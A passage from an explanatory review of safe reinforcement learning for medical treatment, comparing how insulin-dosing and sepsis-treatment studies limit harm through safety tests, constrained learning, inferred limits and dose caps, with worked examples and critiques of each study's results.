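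When the physician's first guess is poor, the patient may be able to reduce one harm without increasing the other. Thomas and colleagues repeated the original experiment for the same adult with ranges of 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF. These settings caused both highs and lows, which the dose formula may explain. The table compares the middle of the poor ranges with the near-optimal pair for a 60-gram meal.

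| Glucose before the meal (mg/dL) | CR 10, CF 12.5 | CR 25, CF 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 6.0 units | 2.4 units |
| 180 | 11.8 units | 12.0 units |
| 250 | 17.4 units | 21.3 units |

A person on the poor settings who starts a meal with a glucose of 108 gets less than half the insulin she needs, so her glucose climbs. If it is still high at the next meal, the strong correction gives her too much insulin, and her glucose may then fall too far.

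From these ranges, the algorithm needed only a small amount of data to find policies that passed the test. The policies reduced both time below 70 and time above 180, even though the limit covered only low glucose. None of the policies increased the severity score in 32 trials at each amount of data. Whether limiting one harm worsens another therefore depends heavily on where the patient starts.

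### Ten simulated adults

Thomas and colleagues repeated all four versions of the specification for each of the simulator's ten adults, again with 32 trials. They gave everyone the original ranges of 8.5 to 11 and 10 to 15, which were poor choices for some. For every adult and every harm measure, the algorithm broke the limit in well under 5% of trials, while the comparison learner often made the harm worse.

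The algorithm usually returned a policy when a better one existed. Under the limit on time above 180, it typically found no solution for eight of the ten adults. According to a footnote, the return could not be improved for those eight without more time in hypoglycaemia, but the limit was on high glucose, so the authors probably meant hyperglycaemia. They warn against drawing conclusions from how much low or high glucose each adult had, because that mostly depended on how badly the shared ranges suited that person.

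In each of these trials, the algorithm learned from one adult's days and produced a policy for that adult. A single policy learned from many patients would need fewer days from each, but its limit might not hold for a new patient. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which compares eight other learning methods on a diabetes simulator, reports that policies that met their safety constraints during training often broke them on new patients. Learning separately for each person avoids that problem, but every new patient then spends weeks or months on the first guess.

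### The same experiment in other software

Seldonian Toolkit repeated the experiment with the patient "adult#008" in simglucose, an open-source approximation of an older FDA-approved simulator. The physician's ranges were 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. The algorithm could place a smaller square anywhere inside those ranges instead of choosing from a list. It kept half of the records for the safety test.

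In 100 trials at each amount of data, the algorithm never broke the limit, whereas a learner without the limit or the test still did with as much as 100 days of data. The algorithm first returned policies at about 15 days, sooner than in the original experiment, but it needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to return one in every trial. The patient, the simulator, the harm measure and the type of algorithm all differed from the original, so we can't tell which caused the delay. A clinician still shouldn't expect five months of records to be enough for every patient.

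The new harm measure takes how far a glucose reading falls below 108 mg/dL and raises it to the fifth power. (The printed formula omits the power, but the program includes it.) Forty minutes at 45 mg/dL now count about 15 times as much as a whole day at 90, which corrects the original score's excessive weight on healthy readings. However, a few very bad days can dominate the average, which generally makes it harder to estimate.

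The tutorial also had advantages that no clinic would have. Its limit came from simulating 5,000 days on the physician's ranges, which gave the algorithm an almost exact value for the baseline's harm, whereas the original algorithm had to estimate it from the patient's records. The tutorial used adult#008 because her glucose was less volatile than that of many others, who reached impossible levels within hours on any reasonable settings.

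At first, they let the algorithm choose the size and shape of the smaller range as well as its position. It shrank the range until it contained only a few recorded days, whose results could look excellent by luck. A penalty for small ranges didn't fully solve this, so they fixed the area at one third of the original. A clinician who reviews such a policy should ask how many days of records it is based on.

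### What a real application would still need

Thomas and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, not a treatment. In 2019, Stanford News reported in *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* that the group wasn't ready to test the algorithm on real people. The supplement to their paper discusses what a clinical team would have to settle first.

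The dose formula is too simple because it ignores insulin on board, the insulin from earlier injections that is still working. If she had a reading of 200 before a snack, an hour after a lunch dose of 11.8 units, the formula would add another 7.4 units. In the simulation she ate only three meals a day, so this rarely mattered. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a modern calculator should account for insulin on board and for past and expected exercise. The learner might also adjust the glucose target and the basal insulin.

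Others have explored both kinds of change in simulation. In *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning*, Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar (2020) found that the best dosing rule differed considerably from the standard formula and could avoid episodes of hypoglycaemia. No choice of CR and CF could produce such a rule, so the 27 candidates did not include it. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that adjusts basal insulin as well as the carbohydrate ratio. Its designers blend the learned adjustment to the ratio with a fixed, more conservative rule. This may well prevent some bad adjustments, but choosing the weight on the conservative rule does not set a limit on the probability of harm.

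A richer policy, such as a neural network, would probably need the algorithm that splits the data. With the present design, a physician can check a result such as "CR between 9.5 and 10.75, CF between 10 and 12.5" and object to it, which she could not do with thousands of network weights. Thomas and colleagues leave it to practitioners to weigh this loss against the better performance that a more flexible policy might offer.

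The team would have to choose the reward and the harm measure again, because both came from a research exercise. Thomas and colleagues mention the option of a reward with no penalty within a healthy glucose range. They also ask whether a slight increase in mild lows is acceptable in return for a significant fall in high glucose, and if so, what "slight", "mild" and "significant" mean in numbers. They leave those answers to the practitioner.

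Finally, they recommend more simulation before any clinical use, with the exact formula, algorithm, reward and harm measure that the team plans to use on patients. The new simulations might include exercise, which theirs left out, and a more accurate delay between an injection and the change in glucose that a pump measures.

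## Learning from hospital records under limits on harm

Unlike the randomised insulin calculator, doctors don't choose doses with known probabilities. Researchers working with hospital records often have a program build a model of how patients respond to treatment. The program then searches for a policy that does well in the model while keeping harm below a set limit.

### A ceiling on expected total harm

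A Markov decision process is a model of treatment as a series of steps. At each step the patient is in some state, such as a set of recent measurements, and the policy picks a dose. The patient then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and dose. A constrained Markov decision process also assigns a harm to each step, and the task becomes

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], subject to E[h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …] ≤ c

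where r is the reward at each step, h is the harm and c is the ceiling. There can be several harms, each with its own ceiling. Suppose h is 1 for every four-hour block in which a septic patient's arterial pressure falls below 55 mm Hg, and 0 for every other block. If we ignore γ, a ceiling of 0.5 allows an average of one such block for every two patients.

A patient who dies after eight hours can add at most two blocks of low pressure to this total, while one who survives for three days can add up to 18. A policy under which the sickest patients die sooner could therefore meet the ceiling more easily, so a clinician who limits a total like this one should also set a separate limit on deaths.

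To find a policy that meets the ceiling, many programs use a Lagrange multiplier. It is a price λ on each unit of harm, like the λ in the fixed penalty, except that the program keeps changing it:

new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − ceiling)

The penalty weight on harm rises while the policy's harm is above the ceiling and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero.

The four insulin policies from the earlier penalty example show how this works. The strong doses kept the patient's blood sugar in range 75% of the time, with 8 low days in 100. The moderate doses kept it in range 70% of the time, with 3 low days in 100. Suppose her clinician sets a ceiling of 4 low days in 100, and the step size is 0.15.

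| Round | λ | Policy with the best score | Low days per 100 | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Strong doses | 8 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | Strong doses | 8 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.20 | Moderate doses | 3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Moderate doses | 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | Strong doses | 8 | 1.50 |

The clinician sets the limit on harm, and the program finds the penalty needed to stay within it. For the second patient in that example, whom the strong doses kept in range 83% of the time, the strong doses still scored higher than the moderate ones under a fixed penalty of 2. A multiplier would keep rising until it passed 2.6, where the moderate doses begin to score higher.

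In the table, λ never settles but repeats a cycle from round 5 on. The strong doses are chosen in one round in five, and the average over the cycle is exactly 4 low days. This matches the true solution, which uses the strong doses on a random fifth of days and the moderate doses on the rest. That mixture keeps the patient in range 71% of the time, slightly more than the moderate doses alone, and reaches the ceiling of 4 low days. A clinician may not expect that ceiling to produce a policy that sometimes gives doses she would reject. A program that stopped after round 5 would return the strong doses, which exceed the ceiling when used alone.

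The example also treats the number of lows each policy causes as known. In practice the number is only an estimate, and the multiplier compares that estimate with the ceiling. A policy with an estimated 3.9 low days passes, even if the records are so few that the true figure could easily be 6. The Seldonian safety test guards against this with its margin for error. Designers can use a multiplier to find a candidate policy and then apply the safety test to it.

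### No worse than the clinicians on any objective

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, say the major limitation of constrained Markov decision processes is that the user has to know the number for each ceiling in advance. Their method compares policies with the clinicians' own results instead. The user lists several objectives, each with its own score, and gives each one a weight. The method then looks for the policy with the best weighted total among those that, with probability at least 1 − δ, do about as well as the clinicians on every objective separately. Badly chosen weights can make the policy less useful, but the limit on each objective still applies.

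SPIBB stands for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It keeps the new policy close to the clinicians' policy wherever the records are thin. For every state x and dose a, the program calculates an error e(x, a), which is large if clinicians rarely gave that dose in that state. The new policy π may differ from the clinicians' policy π₀ only as far as

Σ e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − π₀(a|x)| ≤ ε

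where the sum covers all the doses, π(a|x) is the probability of giving dose a in state x, and ε is a small number that the designer chooses. Suppose ε is 0.01, and e is 0.02 for two doses with thousands of records each and 0.5 for a dose with only a handful. The policy can shift up to 25 percentage points of probability from one common dose to the other, because 0.25 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.01. It can shift only about 2 points from a common dose to the rare one.

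A second rule applies to each objective. The program's model must predict that, if the new policy chose the next dose and the clinicians chose all the later ones, the result would be at least as good as if the clinicians chose every dose. The program solves a small optimisation problem for every state to find the best doses that satisfy both rules.

Satija and colleagues tested this on the records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis, using the same 750 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the AI Clinician. One objective was survival, scored as 100 points if the patient lived and −100 if not. The other was to avoid rare treatments, with a 10-point penalty for each dose that clinicians had given fewer than 10 times in the same state. The table shows estimated averages over 10 random splits of the records, with the rare-treatment penalty as a positive number.

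| Weights | Method | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted total, no limits | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | Weighted total, no limits | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equally | Multi-objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Rare treatment only | Weighted total, no limits | 58.3 | 0.04 |
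| Rare treatment only | Multi-objective SPIBB | 76.1 | 0.07 |

A penalty of 13.6 means clinicians gave about 1.4 rare doses per patient. When the weights counted only survival, the learner without limits doubled that figure, while multi-objective SPIBB changed little. When the weights counted only rare treatment, the learner without limits reduced survival. With equal weights, an ordinary weighted sum did as well as the method with limits. Satija and colleagues call that a rare case because good weights are usually hard to find, as their tests on small artificial problems showed.

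The limits also affected how often the policy recommended vasopressors. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave none. The policy that maximised only survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states, including large doses in 295. Multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93, including large doses in 47.

The survival scores are hard to believe. If we ignore the discount, a score of 97.7 would mean nearly 99% of these patients survived, but many people with sepsis die whatever the treatment. The estimates come from a doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with a model of how patients respond. Satija and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence that the policies are ready for intensive care.

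The guarantee is weaker than δ alone suggests. It allows each objective to be worse than under the clinicians by up to

ε × v / (1 − γ)

where v is the largest value the objective can reach. For survival v is 100, and the team set γ at 0.99. With ε at 0.01, the smallest value in their artificial tests, the allowed loss is 100 points, which is half the distance between certain survival and certain death. The real loss is probably far smaller, but a clinician who asks what the method promises should ask for this number as well as δ.

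The other weakness is that the method uses rarity to measure harm, and a rare dose isn't necessarily harmful. The dangerous choice can be a common one. In the AI Clinician hazard analysis, it was leaving very low blood pressure untreated. A rare dose can also be the right one. When Satija and colleagues deleted every state and dose with fewer than 100 records, instead of penalising them, ordinary learning scored 11.3 for survival, against 66.0 for the clinicians. The method doesn't require rarity as the measure, however. A clinician could replace it with a count of untreated low pressures, and the same rules would apply.

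### Keeping patients in territory the records cover

Multi-objective SPIBB limits unusual doses, but a series of ordinary doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. This happened in the simulated glucose experiment, where small dose changes added up. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore limit both unusual doses and movement into conditions that the records hardly cover.

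The method starts from a constrained Markov decision process, which sets a limit on each kind of harm. The harms are oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight an hour, two thresholds from clinical guidelines. A clinician could supply others. The program learns from the records how patients' conditions change. It also trains a classifier, the guardian, to recognise combinations of condition and dose that lie outside the records. Each visit to such a combination counts as another kind of harm, with its own limit. Finally, the program uses constrained policy optimisation, which improves the policy in small steps and is designed to keep every step within the limits.

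Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive care stays, with 13 changing measurements per patient and continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor. They trained policies with and without each safeguard.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality | Vasopressor change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 0.004% | – | 48.1 |
| Limits on oxygen and urine | 0.004% | – | 50.5 |
| Guardian only | 57% | 2.3% | 1.2 |
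| Limits and guardian | 55% | 1.4% | 4.3 |
| Clinicians | – | 6.3% | 4.3 |

The last column measures how much the dose changes from one step to the next. The second row shows the risk of relying on ceilings alone. That policy looked safe by two measures, with fewer states of low oxygen or low urine output than the clinicians had. But it almost never agreed with a clinician, and its vasopressor doses swung about 12 times as much as theirs. It had probably reached a region where the model wrongly predicted good oxygen levels and urine output.

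With both safeguards, the doses changed about as smoothly as the clinicians' doses, and estimated mortality fell by 78%. That would be an extraordinarily large effect for any treatment, and it was estimated rather than observed in patients treated under the policy. The policy with the guardian alone also made low oxygen and low urine output less common, so some of the benefit came from staying close to ordinary care.

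The reward, which is 1 divided by the SOFA score, also favors healthier patients. SOFA is a standard measure of organ failure that rises as more organs fail. Moving from a score of 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while moving from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008. The policy therefore earns about 66 times as much for a one-point improvement in a patient who is nearly well as for the same improvement in one who is close to death. The limits on oxygen and urine protect the sicker patient a little, but they apply to average totals, so some patients can still spend long periods below both thresholds.

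Yan and colleagues prove that a policy will, with high probability, stay within the true ceilings if the program uses slightly lower ones. The margin needed depends on the error in the patient model, and its formula includes a constant that nobody can measure from the records. The proof is for a guardian built from polynomials, but the experiments used a simpler approximation.

The formula for how many records the guardian needs looks like a misprint. For a δ of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives 13 recorded decisions, too few to map 13 measurements and two doses. The usual bound of this kind squares the tolerance instead of the number of records, and would require about 15,000. The team had more decisions than that, but a small hospital should not rely on the printed formula.

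### Lactate and the hours between decisions

The methods so far check for harm once per step. If a step lasts four hours, a patient can deteriorate and recover, or deteriorate and die, between two checks. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, let the policy choose the time until the next check as well as the dose, up to a maximum number of checks. The limit applies to every moment:

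P(the patient stays in the safe region throughout) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted probability that the patient leaves it. This is stricter than a ceiling on average harm, because a single brief breach counts against the policy.

The harm signal is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues don't get enough oxygen. To cover the time between checks, the method adds the largest likely rise before the next check to the present level, and the sum must stay within the limit. Suppose the limit is 8.5 mmol/L and lactate could rise by 0.5 an hour. A patient at 7 can wait three hours for the next check, but a patient at 8 can wait only one. The method also divides α among the checks. With eight checks and an α of 0.05, the probability that the condition fails at any one check can be at most about 0.3%.

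The team tested the idea on a simulator of one representative sepsis patient, with eight checks and 500 simulated stays for each policy. They compared flexible timing with equal intervals, using learners with and without a lactate limit.

| Learner | Timing of checks | Stays counted as safe | Average lactate (mmol/L) | Average SOFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With limit | Flexible | 100% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
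| With limit | Equal intervals | 0.6% | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| No limit | Flexible | 26% | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| No limit | Equal intervals | 0% | 8.2 | 8.3 |

A second pair of learners showed a similar pattern for safety, with flexible timing and a limit working well together but neither being enough by itself. In the second row, a learner with a limit returned a policy that broke the limit in almost every stay. A Seldonian algorithm whose test detected this would have reported "no solution found", but an ordinary constrained learner returns its best policy even if that policy breaks the limit.

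The 100% safety rate deserves some caution because it covers only the period from hour 20 onwards, while the formal limit covers the whole stay. The experiments also used one fixed margin instead of recalculating the likely rise for each patient and interval. And the learners had unlimited access to the simulator, which avoids the hardest part of learning from old records.

The biggest question is whether a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L makes medical sense. Wang and colleagues say they chose it to accommodate the complexity of sepsis, and that the choice needs more scrutiny. Clinicians regard lactate above 2 as abnormal, and mortality rises significantly above 4, so the limit permits levels that would alarm intensive care doctors. Even under the policy with a perfect safety rate, lactate averaged 6.2. Many patients arrive with lactate above 4, so a limit of 4 from the first hour would often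 be impossible to meet. A clinician might instead require that lactate fall by a certain share every few hours, or that it stay below 4 once it has fallen that far.

Much the same team has also built a benchmark on which others can test such limits. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) turns patient records into simulators that predict a patient's condition after any length of time. In the sepsis version, the reward combines a SOFA-based score with a penalty for vasopressor use. The benchmark reports lactate separately, so a good SOFA score can't make up for a dangerous lactate. A second version covers acute low blood pressure, and designers can swap in another disease with its own harm signals. Two of the learners included for comparison use multipliers.

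MedGym also has simulators for individual patients, clusters of similar patients and the whole population, so a designer can check whether a policy that is safe on average is safe for each simulated person. But each individual simulator is trained on one patient's record, which contains only the doses that patient received. Its predictions for very different doses depend mostly on the simplified physiology built into it. A designer can use MedGym to find problems worth investigating, such as a policy that breaks its lactate limit, but not to establish that a policy will work in real patients.

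### Counting the patients who do worse

Li and colleagues build the share of individuals harmed, which they call the harm rate, into learning in two stages. For every recorded decision, the program estimates the probability that the chosen treatment gave a worse result than a reference treatment would have. It then subtracts a multiple of that probability from the recorded outcome:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

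In the second stage, an ordinary offline learner uses the adjusted outcomes in place of the originals. The clinician supplies the outcome, the reference treatment and β, which represents how much average benefit she would give up to avoid harming individuals. Since the method only changes the data, a designer can add it to an existing learner.

Like any penalty weight, β is hard to choose. In the earlier insulin example, the new rule raised average time in range by 4 points, and its estimated harm rate was 39% or 19%, depending on the assumed correlation. The old rule is the reference, so its harm rate is 0. The new rule therefore scores higher only if β × harm rate is less than 4 points, which requires a β below about 10 if the harm rate is 39% and below about 22 if it is 19%. With β at 15, the program would choose the old rule under the first assumption and the new rule under the second.

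A designer could treat β as a multiplier and raise it until the estimated harm rate met a ceiling, such as one patient in five. The clinician would then not have to choose β, but the estimate would still depend on the assumed correlation. Li and colleagues prove that the harm rate stays controlled under certain conditions. One of these is that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the result, which is rarely true of hospital records.

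The harm rate also compares outcomes one step at a time. If a large vasopressor dose improves the next blood pressure reading but damages the patient's fingers two days later, the dose is not counted as harmful at the first step. The method suits treatments whose effect appears before the next decision. Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which measures how much worse off the harmed patients are. A clinician who cares more about one disastrous harm than ten slight ones should use the harm value instead of the harm rate.

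### Inferring the limits from clinicians' past doses

The methods so far require someone to write down the harm. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, try to infer it from what clinicians have done. They argue that fixed thresholds ignore how much individual patients can tolerate, and that every new treatment would need a new set. Doctors already adjust for such differences, often giving different vasopressor doses to patients with the same current measurements because their histories differ.

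The method looks for rules that would explain why clinicians avoided some treatments. First, a program learns from the records to imitate clinicians' doses and to predict how patients respond. The researchers then use it to generate 10-step treatment sequences with a higher reward than clinicians achieved. They assume that these treatments must have broken some rule the clinicians were following. A neural network learns to give the real histories a low score and the generated ones a high score. A constrained learner then uses this score in place of the harm.

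Because of this assumption, if the program finds a treatment that is better than current care, the network learns to classify it as a violation. The method also assumes that clinicians' decisions were the best possible, in both safety and results, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

The inferred limits were tested on sepsis records, with a focus on vasopressor doses (in µg/kg/min) that were too high or changed too suddenly. The comparison was DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

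| | Clinicians | DDPG, no limit | Handwritten limit | Inferred limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses above 0.75 | 2.3% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes of more than 0.75 | 2.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

The inferred limit removed every excessive dose and every sudden change. Fang and colleagues say that the handwritten limit did so only by withholding the drug, whereas theirs allowed more appropriate doses. But they give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, so a policy that never exceeds 0.11 barely enters that range. A patient in deep shock may need several times as much. A policy can always avoid overdoses by giving very little, which is why the earlier hazard list for sepsis included underdosing.

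The handwritten limit doesn't explain its own poor result either. It added a penalty of 1 when the vasopressor dose exceeded 1 µg/kg/min, and another when fluids exceeded 2 litres in four hours. A vasopressor dose of 0.5 µg/kg/min would have drawn no penalty, so something else in the training must have kept the learned doses near zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that clinicians write bad limits.

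Fang and colleagues also used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to write a limit. The resulting limit kept both handwritten thresholds and added a cost for sudden changes in vasopressor dose. To compare the three sources of limits, they took equal numbers of survivors and patients who had died, picked the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's, and calculated the percentage who had survived. A policy with no relation to survival would score about 50%. The table gives the results for four constrained learners on fluids and vasopressors together.

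| Learner | No limit | Handwritten | GPT-4 | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 56.2% |
| COptiDICE | 51.3% | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 49.4% | 53.7% | 57.9% | 54.5% |
| Constrained decision transformer | 58.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% |

The inferred limit performed best with three of the four learners, though its lead with COptiDICE was smaller than the variation between runs. GPT-4's limit performed best with the other. With the last learner, both written limits did worse than no limit. The choice of learner mattered about as much as the source of the limit.

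The score favours cautious policies. Doctors give little vasopressor to patients who are less ill, and those patients usually survive, so a policy that recommends low doses will match the doses many survivors received without having helped anyone.

Other tests of the policy with inferred limits gave conflicting results. Of 10 policies, it had the best estimated return under weighted importance sampling and the worst under a doubly robust estimator, where even random doses did better. Its vasopressor doses typically differed from the clinicians' by 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that gave no vasopressor. A policy whose highest dose is 0.11 can't be that much further from the clinicians than one that gives none, so the 1.13 and 0.11 figures must come from different scales or different policies.

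There is still a good case for inferring limits. Few hospitals have a safety engineer and an intensive care consultant with several weeks to spare for a hazard analysis. Even experts forget things, and clinicians often know that a dose is wrong for a patient without being able to state the rule. A method that recovered such knowledge would identify harms that nobody thought to list. The inferred cost is also sensible in some respects, since it rises with lactate and SOFA score, and when blood pressure or heart rate leaves the normal range.

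Fang and colleagues attribute the higher mortality among patients with a high cost largely to poor decisions, but the network may simply have learned to recognise severe illness. Lactate and SOFA score measure how ill a patient is, and very ill patients die more often even with perfect care. If the cost partly reflects how ill patients already were, a learner can't reduce that part by choosing better doses.

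Inferred limits also preserve clinicians' habits, including bad ones. If doctors in the records often leave low blood pressure untreated, the network learns that this is normal and gives it a low cost. A written limit could forbid leaving it untreated. A clinician can also object to the number in "oxygen saturation of at least 92%", but she can judge a neural network's cost only by trying it on examples. Without a written definition of the harm, she also can't say what a ceiling on the total cost means for a patient.

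Inference seems most useful for helping clinicians write limits. The program could show them the histories with the highest inferred costs, and they could decide which ones contain a real harm and write a measure for it. They would still have to look for harms that are common in the records, because the network will tend to miss those.

The table compares what each approach asks for and what it offers in return.

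| Method | Who states the harm | Kind of limit | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Markov decision process with a multiplier | Clinician or designer | Ceiling on expected total harm | None for limited data, unless the designer adds a safety test |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, Satija and colleagues | Clinician, as a list of scored objectives | Each objective about as good as under the clinicians | Holds with probability 1 − δ, but the permitted loss can be large |
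| Guarded offline learning, Yan and colleagues | Designer, from clinical guidelines | Ceilings on expected totals, and on leaving the territory of the records | High probability, with a margin that nobody can calculate from the records |
| Continuous-time method, Wang and colleagues | Designer, as a lactate level | Probability of any breach during the stay | High probability, if the bounds on how fast patients change are right |
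| Counterfactually safe learning, Li and colleagues | Clinician, by choosing the outcome and reference treatment | Penalty on the share of patients who do worse | Bound on the harm rate, under assumptions the records cannot confirm |
| Inferred limits, Fang and colleagues | Nobody; a program infers it from past doses | Ceiling on an inferred cost | None |

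## Capping or overriding doses at the time of treatment

The methods so far try to make the policy itself safer. A clinician can also set a fixed rule, and software then blocks or changes any proposed dose that breaks it. A dose cap, such as "never more than 10 units at once", is the easiest limit to state. It requires no harm measure, δ or past histories, and anyone who can read a dose can check it. It also applies to every dose from the first day, whereas a policy can meet a limit on average harm and still have a few terrible days. The physician's ranges in the mealtime experiment had a similar effect because they set the smallest and largest dose for each meal.

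### Cutting a proposed dose step by step

Most dose rules are of four kinds. A maximum dose replaces any larger one. A limit on change keeps each dose within a set amount of the previous one. A suspension rule stops the drug when a measurement is too low, or when software predicts that it soon will be. A forecast check predicts the effects of each possible dose and permits only doses whose predicted effects are acceptable. If the policy proposes a dose that isn't permitted, the patient receives the nearest permitted dose.

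Suppose a patient's pump is giving 1.2 units of insulin an hour. Her glucose is 170 mg/dL, so the policy proposes 3.0 units an hour, but an earlier mealtime dose is still working. A model predicts that her lowest glucose over the next two hours will be 104 − 30 × the new rate. The software applies four rules in turn.

| Rule | Rates permitted (units an hour) | Rate after this step |
|---|---|---|
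| No more than 2.5 units an hour | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No change of more than 0.5 at once | 0.7 to 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Predicted lowest glucose at least 80 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No insulin if glucose is below 70 now | Any, since glucose is 170 | 0.8 |

The patient receives 0.8 units an hour, about a quarter of what the policy proposed. The first two rules need no model of the patient, but they would have allowed 1.7 units an hour, with a predicted lowest glucose of 53. The third rule prevents hypoglycemia only if its model of the patient is right. If insulin actually works 50% more strongly in this patient than the model assumes, her lowest glucose is 104 − 45 × 0.8 = 68, and she becomes hypoglycemic even though the software followed every rule.

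Rules can also conflict. If the forecast check had capped the dose at 0.3, the limit on dose changes would have blocked the reduction. The clinician has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. For insulin, it should usually be the rule that prevents low blood sugar, but for a vasopressor, the limit on dose changes may have to come first because a sudden drop in dose is itself dangerous.

### How much three insulin controllers owed to their rules

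Three recent studies attached rules to learned insulin controllers and tested them in simulation. In the first, by Zhao and colleagues, the controller reads the past hour's glucose and picks a dose every three minutes, with no information about meals. The reward guides it towards a glucose of about 112.5 mg/dL. The reward is halved outside the range of 70 to 180 and is zero below 50. A separate correction module then multiplies each dose by

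(G / 112.517) × (G / G′)²

where G is the latest glucose reading and G′ is the one before. If the readings are 100 and then 95, the factor is 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.76, and a proposed dose of 0.40 units becomes about 0.30. The module also reduces insulin at night and stops it completely when glucose is below 80.

This module can raise a dose as well as cut it, so it isn't a cap. If the readings are 190 and then 200, the factor is 1.97, and the patient gets nearly twice the policy's dose. The latest reading appears in the formula three times, so a reading that is 5% too high adds about 16% to the dose. The formula also doesn't account for insulin that is still working from earlier doses.

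Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 30 simulated patients and followed each patient for 10 days. The median patient spent 87% of the time in range and 0.75% below 70, and no patient went below 50 or above 300. With a conventional controller that received carbohydrate counts, the figures were 77% in range and 2.9% below 70. With an earlier learned controller that, like Zhao's policies, received no meal information, they were 73% and 0.73%.

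The team compared combinations of ten training techniques but did not report a run without the correction module, so we don't know how much the module contributed to safety. Patients spent almost the same amount of time below 70 mg/dL with the earlier learned controller, which suggests that the new controller's improvement came mostly from reducing high glucose.

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* adds a learned forecast of the patient's glucose. Once the forecast's typical error falls below 15 mg/dL, the program simulates 30 possible dose sequences over the next half hour, discards those that lead to dangerous glucose levels, and uses the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If none remains, a limiter adjusts the policy's dose with a formula like Zhao and colleagues', but stops insulin only when glucose is below 54 mg/dL.

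The paper gives the threshold for discarding a sequence as 70 in one place and 54 in another. With a threshold of 54, the program would accept a forecast of 60, which it would reject with a threshold of 70. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the true value would be below 54 about a third of the time when the forecast is 60. The forecast also ends well before rapid-acting insulin peaks, so it misses most of the dose's effect.

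The table shows the percentage of time that 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated children spent at each level. Standard dosing had the advantage of receiving the carbohydrate content of each meal 20 minutes ahead.

| Group | Method | Below 54 | Below 70 | 70 to 180 | Above 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Standard dosing | 0.09 | 0.95 | 69.9 | 5.0 |
| Adults | Learned policy alone | 0.11 | 1.43 | 70.0 | 2.9 |
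| Adults | With forecasts and limiter | 0.10 | 1.62 | 72.5 | 1.6 |
| Children | Standard dosing | 1.94 | 7.95 | 66.5 | 4.6 |
| Children | Learned policy alone | 0.29 | 3.51 | 53.2 | 17.9 |
| Children | With forecasts and limiter | 0.19 | 3.21 | 55.2 | 15.8 |

In adults, the forecasts and limiter barely changed the time spent low. The benefit came from fewer highs, which is useful but may not be what a reader expects from a "safety limiter". The children had fewer lows than under standard dosing but spent nearly 16% of their time above 250. The study tested the forecasts and the limiter only together, so it can't show what the limiter did by itself.

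Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, used the simplest rule, capping the infusion rate at 0.09 units per minute for every patient, regardless of weight. They fitted a model of glucose and insulin to the records of each of six people with type 1 diabetes, trained policies offline with two algorithms, and tested the policies on the fitted models. Policies from both algorithms kept glucose between 80 and 180 mg/dL for longer than the recorded doses did.

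The learned doses seldom reached the maximum, so the cap probably had little to do with the good results. It would not have prevented many lows either, because the maximum rate delivers 5.4 units in an hour. In a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that much insulin could eventually lower glucose by 270 mg/dL. Only one of the six people had significant lows in the records, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on preventing lows is weaker than their evidence on highs.

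It is also unclear how the cap was set. The paper describes it both as taken from the highest rate in the six patients' records and as double the highest recorded rate, to give the policies more freedom. A clinician should know which of these limits she is approving.

### The same policies with and without an override

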